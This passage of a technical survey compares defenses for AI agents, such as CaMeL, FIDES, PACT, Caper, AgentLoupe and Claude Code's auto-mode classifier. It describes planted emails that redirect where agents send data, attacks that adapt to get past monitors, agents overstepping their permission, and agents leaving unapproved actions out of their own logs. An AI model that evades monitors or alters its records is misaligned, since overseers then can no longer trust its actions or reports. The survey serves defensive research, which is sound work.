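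Newer designs still use exact rules but change how the rules are made or applied. In ToolFence, an isolated model uses only the user's request and reviewed tool descriptions to mark which arguments, such as a recipient, carry authority. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes code that compares each call with a plan derived from the trusted task. A reasoning model examines only the calls that don't fit the plan, so checking takes little compute but can't catch a harmful call that the plan allows.

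### Planning before reading

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL in 2025 to keep planted text from changing the agent's plan. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes the plan as a short program, before anyone opens an email.
2. A quarantined model, which can't call tools, reads untrusted text and extracts the information the plan needs.
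3. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy examines the arguments and these records, then allows or denies the call.

If the user typed Dana's address, it is in the plan from the start. The planted email can't replace that address, because the model that wrote the plan never reads the email.

Suppose the user instead asks the agent to find Dana's address in the team's messages. The plan is still correct, but the quarantined model may extract the attacker's address. The interpreter has recorded that the address came from the messages, so a policy that requires a trusted recipient blocks the call. The policy would also block the call if the model extracted Dana's real address, because that address would come from the messages too.

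CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), and completed 67 percent of the tasks, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). When Nikolaou and colleagues compared CaMeL with their own extension, CaMeLoT, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, CaMeL completed 49 of 97 tasks. In 22 tasks, neither system's plan did what the user wanted, which a stronger model might fix. In another 17, both systems blocked the plan because it broke a security rule. The run did not include an undefended agent, so it doesn't show how many tasks the agent would have completed without the defense.

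CaMeLoT moves some of the checks to before the first tool call. It turns the plan into a finite-state machine and checks whether any path sends a message to an untrusted recipient. Wagner and Soto used the same kind of model to search for undetected attacks. If CaMeLoT finds such a path, the planner receives it and can revise the plan. This saves the time and tokens (the units of text a model processes) that would be used on a plan that fails at its last step. CaMeLoT could reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 rules for AgentDojo tools that change something. Some of the other six depend on facts known only during the run, such as who can currently read a shared file.

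CaMeLoT can also enforce the order of steps, such as requiring a person's approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. In a simulated security team, it caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. This was expected, because Nikolaou and colleagues chose rules that CaMeL can't easily express.

### Labels that travel with the data

FIDES, a Microsoft design, uses information-flow control, which labels data by origin or secrecy and limits where it may go. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data a label with two parts. One part marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it. If the agent combines x and y into z, then z is untrusted if either input is, and its readers are the people who may read both:

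readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Suppose a report draws on a sales file that Ana, Dana and Lee may read and a memo that Dana, Lee and Max may read. Only Dana and Lee may receive the report.

FIDES applies two main rules. The trusted-action rule allows a tool call if no untrusted text influenced the decision to make it. The permitted-flow rule allows data to leave only if every recipient is permitted to read it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup in which a tool that sends data out has to satisfy only one of these rules.

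If the agent has not read the planted email, the trusted-action rule lets it send the report to the address the user gave. Once it has read the email, that rule blocks both addresses, but the permitted-flow rule still lets the report go to Dana, a permitted reader, and blocks the outside address. A list of permitted readers can therefore distinguish Dana's real address from a false one even when both come from an untrusted message.

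FIDES hides untrusted text in variables because an agent that reads such text would soon be unable to do much. The planner receives only a variable's name and can pass it to a tool or to a quarantined model. It can also open the variable, but its later actions then count as influenced by untrusted text. It can instead ask the quarantined model a yes-or-no question, which gives an attacker at most one bit of influence. Costa and colleagues did not use this option in their evaluation.

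With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without its rules, and none against FIDES with them. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes in the last case, which Costa and colleagues rejected after checking them by hand. Adding the same rules to the ordinary agent also stopped every attack, but the rules reduced the share of tasks completed when there was no attack:

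| Environment | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| All 97 tasks | about 82% | about 41% | about 52% |

The labels gave FIDES an advantage that a real operator wouldn't have. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels matched exactly where attacks could appear. But part of the drop in completed tasks came from GPT-4o's difficulty with variables. FIDES completed 41 percent of the travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68 percent with OpenAI's o1.

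These designs can also require a lot of computation. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted both to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The CaMeL version added 1.88 times the undefended agent's token count. The FIDES version added 29.6 times that count because it sent the full history back to the planner at every step.

Kolluri and colleagues built a successor to FIDES called PRUDENTIA. It gives the planner the labels and rules so the planner can avoid steps that would break the rules. It can also ask a person to vouch for a piece of data once, instead of approving every action based on it, so if Dana's email contains ten small jobs, a single approval can cover them all.

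They argue that comparing a protected agent with an unprotected one exaggerates how much protection hurts performance, because many real agents must get a person's approval before every consequential action. Under that rule, an ordinary agent using o3-mini could complete 24.3 percent of AgentDojo tasks without needing any approvals, compared with 50.1 percent for FIDES and 59.1 percent for PRUDENTIA. This comparison is fair only for a company that already requires such approvals.

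PRUDENTIA did best on WASP, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use websites. Attack success ranged from 14.6 to 61.1 percent without the defense, depending on the model and website, and was zero with it. Task completion stayed the same or rose in every setting, because planted instructions no longer confused the planner. However, the agent only had to post a comment or upvote a post, so it never needed to read untrusted text to decide what to do.

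*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents PACT, a system that applies different rules to different arguments of a tool call. For example, a web page may supply the text of an email but not the recipient's address. With the three strongest models tested, PACT stopped every AgentDojo attack and completed 38.1 to 46.4 percent of tasks, 8 to 16 percentage points more than CaMeL.

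CaMeL's policies examine individual arguments, and Costa and colleagues explain how FIDES can require a trusted recipient and still accept an untrusted message. Fan and colleagues' claim that both systems can judge only whole calls is therefore too strong. But the rules Costa and colleagues tested did not check arguments, so PACT goes further than the version of FIDES they evaluated.

### Why looking normal doesn't help

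A similarity score changes gradually with the text, so an attacker can make an action look more normal one change at a time. A rule that compares the recipient with dana@firm.example gives the same result however the email is worded, and an address with one wrong character fails. A data-flow label depends on where the data came from, so rewording the planted text doesn't change it. Fan and colleagues make the same argument, assuming the system has recorded the origin correctly.

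Adding ordinary activity doesn't help an attacker either, because labels don't average out as embeddings do. One untrusted input makes the result untrusted, whether there are ten inputs or ten thousand. The rules also check each call separately, so surrounding a forbidden call with harmless ones makes no difference.

In Wagner and Soto's terms, the rule about Dana's address removes from A every record in which the email tool sends the report to anyone else. If the attack depends on such an email, A and M no longer overlap. But if the agent can also upload files to a website and no rule covers uploads, it can still send the report out that way. Bhatkar and colleagues' system-call detector also limited which sources could be paired with which destinations, but it learned those limits from past runs.

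*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent evidence. With GPT-4o-mini, five defenses kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero. Attacks that adapted to the defense succeeded more often against all of them except Progent. The success rate rose from 0 to 28 percent against one defense, a classifier that recognizes planted instructions by their text.

### A firewall with 48 test attacks

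Some rules do consider the wording of a call. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) presents a firewall that intercepts tool calls before they run. It extracts all the text from the arguments, compares it with 22 patterns of known attacks, and then applies the operator's policies. It can allow a call, block it or hold it for a person to review.

AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in the test, raised false alarms on 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2 percent), and added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. Yuan and colleagues chose the attacks from documented techniques, mainly in categories that AEGIS has patterns for. The perfect score therefore shows that the patterns work on the kinds of attack they were written for, but it is weak evidence that they would stop attacks designed to avoid them. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that AEGIS may miss new variants.

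The test would be too small to settle the question even if the attacks were a random sample. With no misses in 48 attempts, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 6 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. Only two of the attacks tried to send data out, as in the report example, and catching both is compatible with a miss rate of up to 78 percent. The only pattern for detecting such attacks checks the size of the data and whether there is an external web address, so it might miss data sent to an outside email address. An operator would have to add a policy to cover email.

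The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, with a plausible range of about 0.4 to 2.6 percent. At 1.2 percent, a million harmless calls would produce 12,000 false alarms. All six observed false alarms came from legitimate database queries containing "or", which one of the patterns treats as a sign of attack. An operator can make an exception for a database tool, but that weakens the check on it.

### Someone has to get the rules right

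Even software that enforces its rules exactly can't stop harmful actions that a missing or wrong rule allows. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes Progent because its guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and people easily make mistakes when writing them. Every call also has to pass through the check. AEGIS can't stop a call made outside the software it monitors, and one way of installing Progent leaves an agent's built-in tools unprotected.

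*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested CaMeL against attacks that falsify data. With normal policies, 23.1 percent of the attacks succeeded. A stricter version, which also tracked indirect influences, stopped them all. The paper warns that complete policies are much harder to write for real systems than for a test.

Automatic tools make this work easier but introduce their own errors. In a test on 20 real tools, PACT assigned the correct role to 87.1 percent of arguments and the correct origin to 77.4 percent of values. If it mislabels an email's recipient as ordinary content, a web page could supply the address. PACT treats doubtful cases as untrusted, which makes such mistakes less dangerous but blocks more legitimate calls. When Fan and colleagues gave it correct origins in small diagnostic tests, it stopped every attack and completed every task.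 The main difficulty is producing correct labels and rules, since enforcing them is comparatively easy.

### Useful work that the rules block

Some tasks require actions that the rules forbid. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks, for example, ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES treats the file as untrusted and blocks the resulting payment, which would be correct if a stranger had written the instructions. This is a major reason completion of the banking tasks fell from 98.8 to 52.5 percent. A person can approve the payment, but Kolluri and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests start approving them without reading carefully.

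Vague requests make the problem worse. "Send the report to dana@firm.example" specifies the action and the recipient, so a rule can check both. With "Send the report to whoever asked for it", the agent has to get the recipient from an email, and with "deal with my inbox", it has to get the action from the emails too. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user had left the choice of action to the content. For such requests, a strict rule blocks most useful actions, while a loose one allows the content to determine what the agent does.

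Benchmark tasks may also be easier to write rules for than real work. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested five defenses on more open-ended tasks while the agent was under attack. An undefended GPT-4o agent completed about half of the tasks. GPT-4o agents with a defense all completed far fewer, often because the defense blocked harmless actions. Some of the defenses were not rule-based, so these results don't show how much rules alone reduce task completion.

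### Harm that the rules allow

The guarantees for CaMeL and FIDES depend on the user, the planning model and the tools being trustworthy. Both systems therefore protect much less against an outside address when the user, the planning model or a tool chooses it.

| Who chooses the outside address | Rule that names permitted recipients | Rule on the address's origin | List of permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
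| Outsider, through planted text | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| Compromised tool, through a false lookup | Stops it if the rule already names the right address | Stops it if the tool's output counts as untrusted | Stops it |
| Malicious user | Stops it only if the organization sets the rule | Does not stop it | Stops it only if the user can't override the list |
| Misaligned model | Stops it | May not stop it, because the model's own text can count as trusted | Stops it only if the model can't override the list |

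The table holds only if the rules and labels are correct. It suggests that organizations worried about their own users or models should rely more on fixed limits on where data may go than on checks of where an instruction came from. Progent supports such limits through general policies that task-specific rules can't override.

An attacker can also work within the permissions that a task needs. Shi and colleagues describe an attack that steers an agent toward one valid product over another. They left two such attacks, in which the agent books a different but legitimate hotel, out of their AgentDojo results. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if the system permits email, a plausible message can carry sensitive data. Tracking the data's origin and readers helps, but it can't stop Dana from forwarding the report after she receives it.

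Information can also leak without any text from the report leaving the company. Suppose the agent opens a public web page only if the report shows a loss. Someone who can observe visits to the page would then learn about the loss. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES doesn't prevent such indirect leaks. Preventing them would mean blocking most outside actions after the agent has read anything confidential.

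Finally, the harm can lie in the report's content. FIDES can allow a message to the right person to include a quarantined model's summary of untrusted emails. A planted email could make the summary empty or change a sales figure, and the message would still follow the rules. Fan et al. and Shi et al. also exclude harmful text in permitted messages from their threat models. An operator could require every part of the message to come from a trusted source, but then the agent could no longer summarize email from outside the company.

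## Can a monitor judge an action by its effects?

A monitor can judge an action by what it changes. This is promising against mimicry because an attacker can alter almost anything about an attack except the result they want. By contrast, a similarity score depends on what the action looks like, and a rule on recipients or data flow covers only the harms somebody anticipated. In Wagner and Soto's terms, a monitor that examines effects looks for members of M, the records that achieve the attacker's goal, instead of learning A, the records that look normal. It still needs a way to observe effects and to determine which ones the user wanted.

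### Three kinds of evidence

Evidence about an action can come from the tool call the agent declares, the operating system's record of what the call sets off, and the resulting change in files, accounts or outgoing data. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the three differ. A coding agent in a sandbox (an isolated environment) without network access runs a project script that supposedly checks which software packages the project needs.

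| Evidence | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Tool call | The agent runs a dependency check |
| Operating system's record | The script reads a file of credentials, then tries to connect to outside addresses |
| Resulting change | No file has changed, and the connections failed |

The call looks routine, and comparing the files before and after would show nothing wrong. The problem appears only in the operating system's record, and the raw trace of this single command is 165 KB, mostly of routine activity.

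The call and its execution can also differ without an attack. The same build command may delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on each project's settings file. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that software between an agent and a program sometimes alters a call, for instance by removing quotation marks or cutting off a long argument. In production sessions on Windows, this happened to 12.0 percent of the Claude Code shell calls that carried code, escape sequences or long text. When the change affected backslashes, the wrong action ran without a reported error in 80.7 percent of cases. A monitor that embeds the declared call may therefore score an action that never took place.

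The operating system's record has a different gap, because many effects happen on other computers. If an agent makes a payment on a bank's website, the local computer records an encrypted connection, and only the bank has a record of the new balance.

### Tracing what an agent sets off

In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) built a tracer that links what an agent's language model wrote to what the computer then did. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs in the kernel (the core of the operating system). Some of these programs copy the text passing between the agent and its model at a point where it is readable. Others record new processes, opened files and network connections.

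AgentSight connects the two streams with three clues: whether a process descends from the agent, whether it acted within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the model's response, and whether the response contained the same file name, address or command. A second language model then checks the combined trace for actions that don't fit the stated goal.

AgentSight's tracing slowed three programming tasks by an average of 2.9 percent. In one case study, an agent followed a planted instruction and sent out a system file. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and the second model gave the trace a high attack score. But Zheng and colleagues report no detection or false-alarm rates, so the case shows only that a trace can contain enough evidence to expose an attack.

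AgentSight's clues fail when an agent writes a file and an unrelated program opens it the next day. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) solves this with labels. Each new prompt to the model gets a number, which passes to the processes that follow from it, the files they write and the connections they open. A program that later opens one of those files gets the number too. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) similarly passes labels between processes and files but doesn't try to recover what the model intended. A label stays on a file however much time passes, whereas the provenance-graph detectors lost the connection to a break-in after a few steps.

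But labels can spread too far. If an agent edits a settings file that every program reads, all those programs inherit its label. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a new label with each prompt and keeping only a link to the old one. Bao and colleagues haven't measured how often labels are wrong or missing, and their evidence of detection is two case studies. AgentLoupe slowed tasks by 4.5 to 8.0 percent, and Agent-Warden by 0.2 to 3.5 percent.

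A tracer records an action's effects, but a separate method is needed to judge them. If that method also measures distance from normal traces, mimicry remains possible, as it was with provenance graphs.

### Running a command before approving it

Trial execution collects the same kind of evidence while there is still time to undo the action. Caper, the system by Wu and colleagues, handles each shell command in four steps:

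1. It saves a snapshot of the agent's sandbox.
2. It runs the command with networking switched off and holds back the output.
3. It condenses the trace into a short report on changed files, attempted connections, credentials read and output.
4. A language model compares the report with the user's task. If it approves, the changes stay and the agent receives the output. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent a reason.

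To test this, Wu and colleagues built 102 dangerous tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. A similarity monitor that embedded only the request and the command would give both tasks the same score.

| What the approving model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
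|---|---|---|
| No approval step | 71.6% | – |
| Request, history and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The approver could tell safe twins from unsafe ones when it saw an action's observed effects, but predicted effects made it cautious about everything. With observed effects, it blocked only one of 102 safe twins, although with a sample of that size the true rate of blocking safe twins could be as high as about 5 percent.

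On SABER, a benchmark with 682 tasks and more varied harms, 6.7 percent of tasks ended in harm with Caper, compared with 19.7 percent without approval and 14.8 to 21.2 percent with six other systems. But the agent safely finished only 48.6 percent of tasks with Caper, compared with 57.4 percent without approval. The sandbox added about half a second to each approved command and 1.5 seconds to each blocked one.

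Good evidence doesn't make up for a weak approver. When Wu and colleagues gave the effects report to a less capable approver on the twin tasks, false blocks fell from 53.9 to 4.9 percent, but harm rose from 25.5 to 33.3 percent.

It also matters who decides whether to undo an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes provisional until the user has reviewed them. Wu and colleagues tested the agent's own corrections rather than a user's review. YoloFS showed the agent a summary after each command and left it to undo any damage. The agent undid changes in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and 33 of the other 36 ended in harm.

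### Predicting effects

Some actions, such as payments, can't be tried out first. *SafePred* (2026) has a language model predict the short- and long-term risks of an action before the agent takes it. The paper's analysis of failures found that such a guard is limited by the quality of the model's reasoning and of the safety policy it receives.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea with four agent models on digital workflows and simulated household tasks. When the guard could block actions, safety scores on the digital workflows rose by 3 to 10 points out of 100. The share of household tasks completed with confirmed safety rose for one model and fell for the other three, though only slightly for one of them. On the digital workflows, runs with the blocking guard used 6.3 times as many tokens as runs without a guard.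 *DreamGuard* (2026) also criticizes the amount of computation needed to have a language model look ahead before each action.

Part of the benefit did not come from accurate predictions. For one model, replacing the predictions' content with irrelevant text raised the safety score by another 3.5 points but lowered task completion by 10.5 points. Inverting the predictions gave a safety score of 90.1, but task completion fell to 13.7. An agent can score well on safety by doing very little, so the safety score is hard to interpret without the completion score.

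Predictions also became less reliable further ahead. Several models missed many more risks when predicting beyond the next action. Their overall accuracy sometimes hardly changed, because most recorded actions were harmless and easy to classify.

### When a language model is the judge

Caper's approver interprets effects that the system has measured, but many other systems ask a language model to judge an action from text alone. Of these, auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has the most published figures. It replaces most permission prompts with a classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a fast filter that errs toward blocking, followed by slower reasoning about whatever the filter flags. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, which could persuade the classifier to approve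 an action, and the tool responses, which may contain planted instructions.

| Test set | Cases | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday tool calls by Anthropic staff | 10,000 | 0.4% of harmless calls blocked |
| Real cases of an agent overstepping | 52 | 17% missed |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |

With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. Better evidence of the action's effects would not have prevented these errors, because they were about what the user wanted.

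Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that the classifier blocked 937 of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands, while paid testers who received the same commands as permission prompts stopped 143. The testers worked in an artificial project, so people may be more careful with their own files. After outside testing, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and its miss rate on the attacks from that testing fell from 12 to 7 percent. The main change was to give it more context about a command's likely effects, such as whether a code repository is public and what unsaved work the command would discard.

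*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test, used tasks that deliberately left the limits of the user's permission unclear, and found far more misses than Anthropic had reported. According to a secondhand summary, besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode missed 81.0 percent of excessive actions and blocked 19.8 percent of acceptable ones. One reason for the misses was that auto mode doesn't send file edits inside the project to the classifier. But the classifier also missed 70.3 percent of the excessive actions it did examine, according to the summary.

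Wu and colleagues' results suggest how much observed effects can improve such a judge. When they replaced auto mode's classifier with Caper, harm fell from 62.7 to 6.9 percent on the twin tasks and from 14.8 to 10.0 percent on SABER. Both versions used an OpenAI model as the judge, so the experiment compares two designs and doesn't measure the classifier Anthropic deploys.

A judge that reads an agent's whole trace makes errors too. Zhang and colleagues had a language model audit every action in 149 recorded workplace runs. It flagged 81.5 percent of the unsafe runs and 11.8 percent of the safe ones. When rules that need little compute chose which actions to audit, the figures fell to 72.8 and 5.9 percent, and the audit used less than a third as many tokens. The full audit caught ten unsafe runs that the selective audit missed, and in five of them the rules had skipped the decisive action.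 In two of those five, the skipped action was a browser click, which the log recorded as an element number without the button's text.

### Google's Agent Anomaly Detection

Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a detector that analyzes agents' logs and traces in three layers. The first uses statistical methods and small machine-learning models to look for unusual sessions. The second is a reasoning step that examines those sessions and produces a verdict with an explanation. The third analyzes individual tool calls and their arguments. The detector covers tool misuse, privilege abuse, failures that spread between agents, agents that abandon their role, and runaway resource use.

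*Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported in September that the system was in private preview. In one example, an inventory agent returns 100 items at a time until a user has the whole catalog. No single call causes an error or clearly breaks a policy, but the session as a whole is unusual.

The analysis runs separately from the agent, so it adds no delay, but an alarm may come after the harm. The language model also examines only what the first layer flags, so a disguised attack may never reach it. The documentation gives no error rates.

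### Harm that comes later or in pieces

A trial run covers only one command at one moment. If the command schedules a task for the following night, the sandbox records a new entry in the scheduler but none of the task's effects. Caper's approver has instructions to consider delayed behavior, but it has to infer that behavior from the entry.

AgentLoupe can connect later effects to their source. In one case study, its labels linked a scheduled task's network connection to the model exchange that had created the task. In the other, they linked a harmful instruction saved in one session to a later session in which the agent followed it. These links help an investigator, but in both cases the effect had already happened.

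Wu and colleagues also warn that code may behave differently after approval than it did in the sandbox. Neither of their benchmarks includes an attacker who adapts to Caper.

Harm can also build up over many permitted steps, as in the inventory example. In a test by Zhao and colleagues, accurate information about each action did not prevent later violations. The agent's safety score was 84.7 when they replaced predictions with results from a separate sandbox, about the same as its 85.1 with ordinary predictions.

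Comparing the start and end of the whole session is better suited to this problem. YoloFS shows the user the net changes to files, so 500 deletions appear as 500 missing files whether the agent made them in one step or in 500. Extra activity can't dilute this result as it would an average, because the harmful changes stay on the list. But harmless changes can make the list too long for anyone to read carefully.

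### Effects that nobody can undo

*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) describes a sandbox that keeps the changes from a tool call if the call succeeds and restores the earlier state if it fails. This protects against broken commands, but a harmful command can succeed, so the design also checks each command against a policy before it runs.

Restoring a sandbox does not undo effects outside it. *DeltaBox* (2026), which describes a system for saving and restoring sandboxes within milliseconds, notes that reversing a write to a remote database requires help from the remote service. *Cordon* (2026), unrelated to the Red Hat log tool of the same name, therefore describes a system that delays outside effects. The system commits a group of actions only if they pass validation, their outside effects are still pending, and their local changes can be reversed.

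Unlike an email, which can wait in an outbox, some requests need an answer before the agent can continue. Wu and colleagues suggest sending these requests to a recorder that returns placeholder answers. That may work for testing a script, but an agent can't book a real flight with placeholder answers. For such tasks, a monitor has to judge the request itself or check the receiving service's records afterward.

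### Records the agent can alter

All of these methods depend on accurate records. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents keep a simple log file that malicious tools can overwrite. One remedy is a hash chain, in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the previous entry, so changing an entry later breaks the chain. But a hash chain can't reveal an action that the agent never logged.

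In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Yue Zhao and colleagues (2026) compare two possible histories. In one, an agent sends two approved emails and logs both. In the other, it also sends an unapproved email and leaves it out of the log. The logs are identical and their signatures are valid, so nobody can tell from the log alone which history occurred. A mail gateway that handles every outgoing message can reveal the difference because it keeps its own record.

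The same paper cites an experiment by Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) that tested 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash chain on the log kept by the agent's own software flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that the US standards agency's cybersecurity center has called for logs that agents can't tamper with. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also recommends that organizations deploying agents protect their logs.

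Some logs are harder to tamper with than others. A kernel tracer is separate from the agent's software but runs on the same machine, so Cui and colleagues have to assume that the attacker hasn't taken control of the kernel. Logging at a gateway on another machine doesn't require that assumption, but it records only the actions that pass through the gateway.

An outside log can reveal an action missing from an agent's own log without showing who took it. In a worked example in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, the agent's log lists three emails and the gateway's lists four. Either the agent or a person using the same account may have sent the fourth. The paper recommends that the gateway also record which program sent each email.
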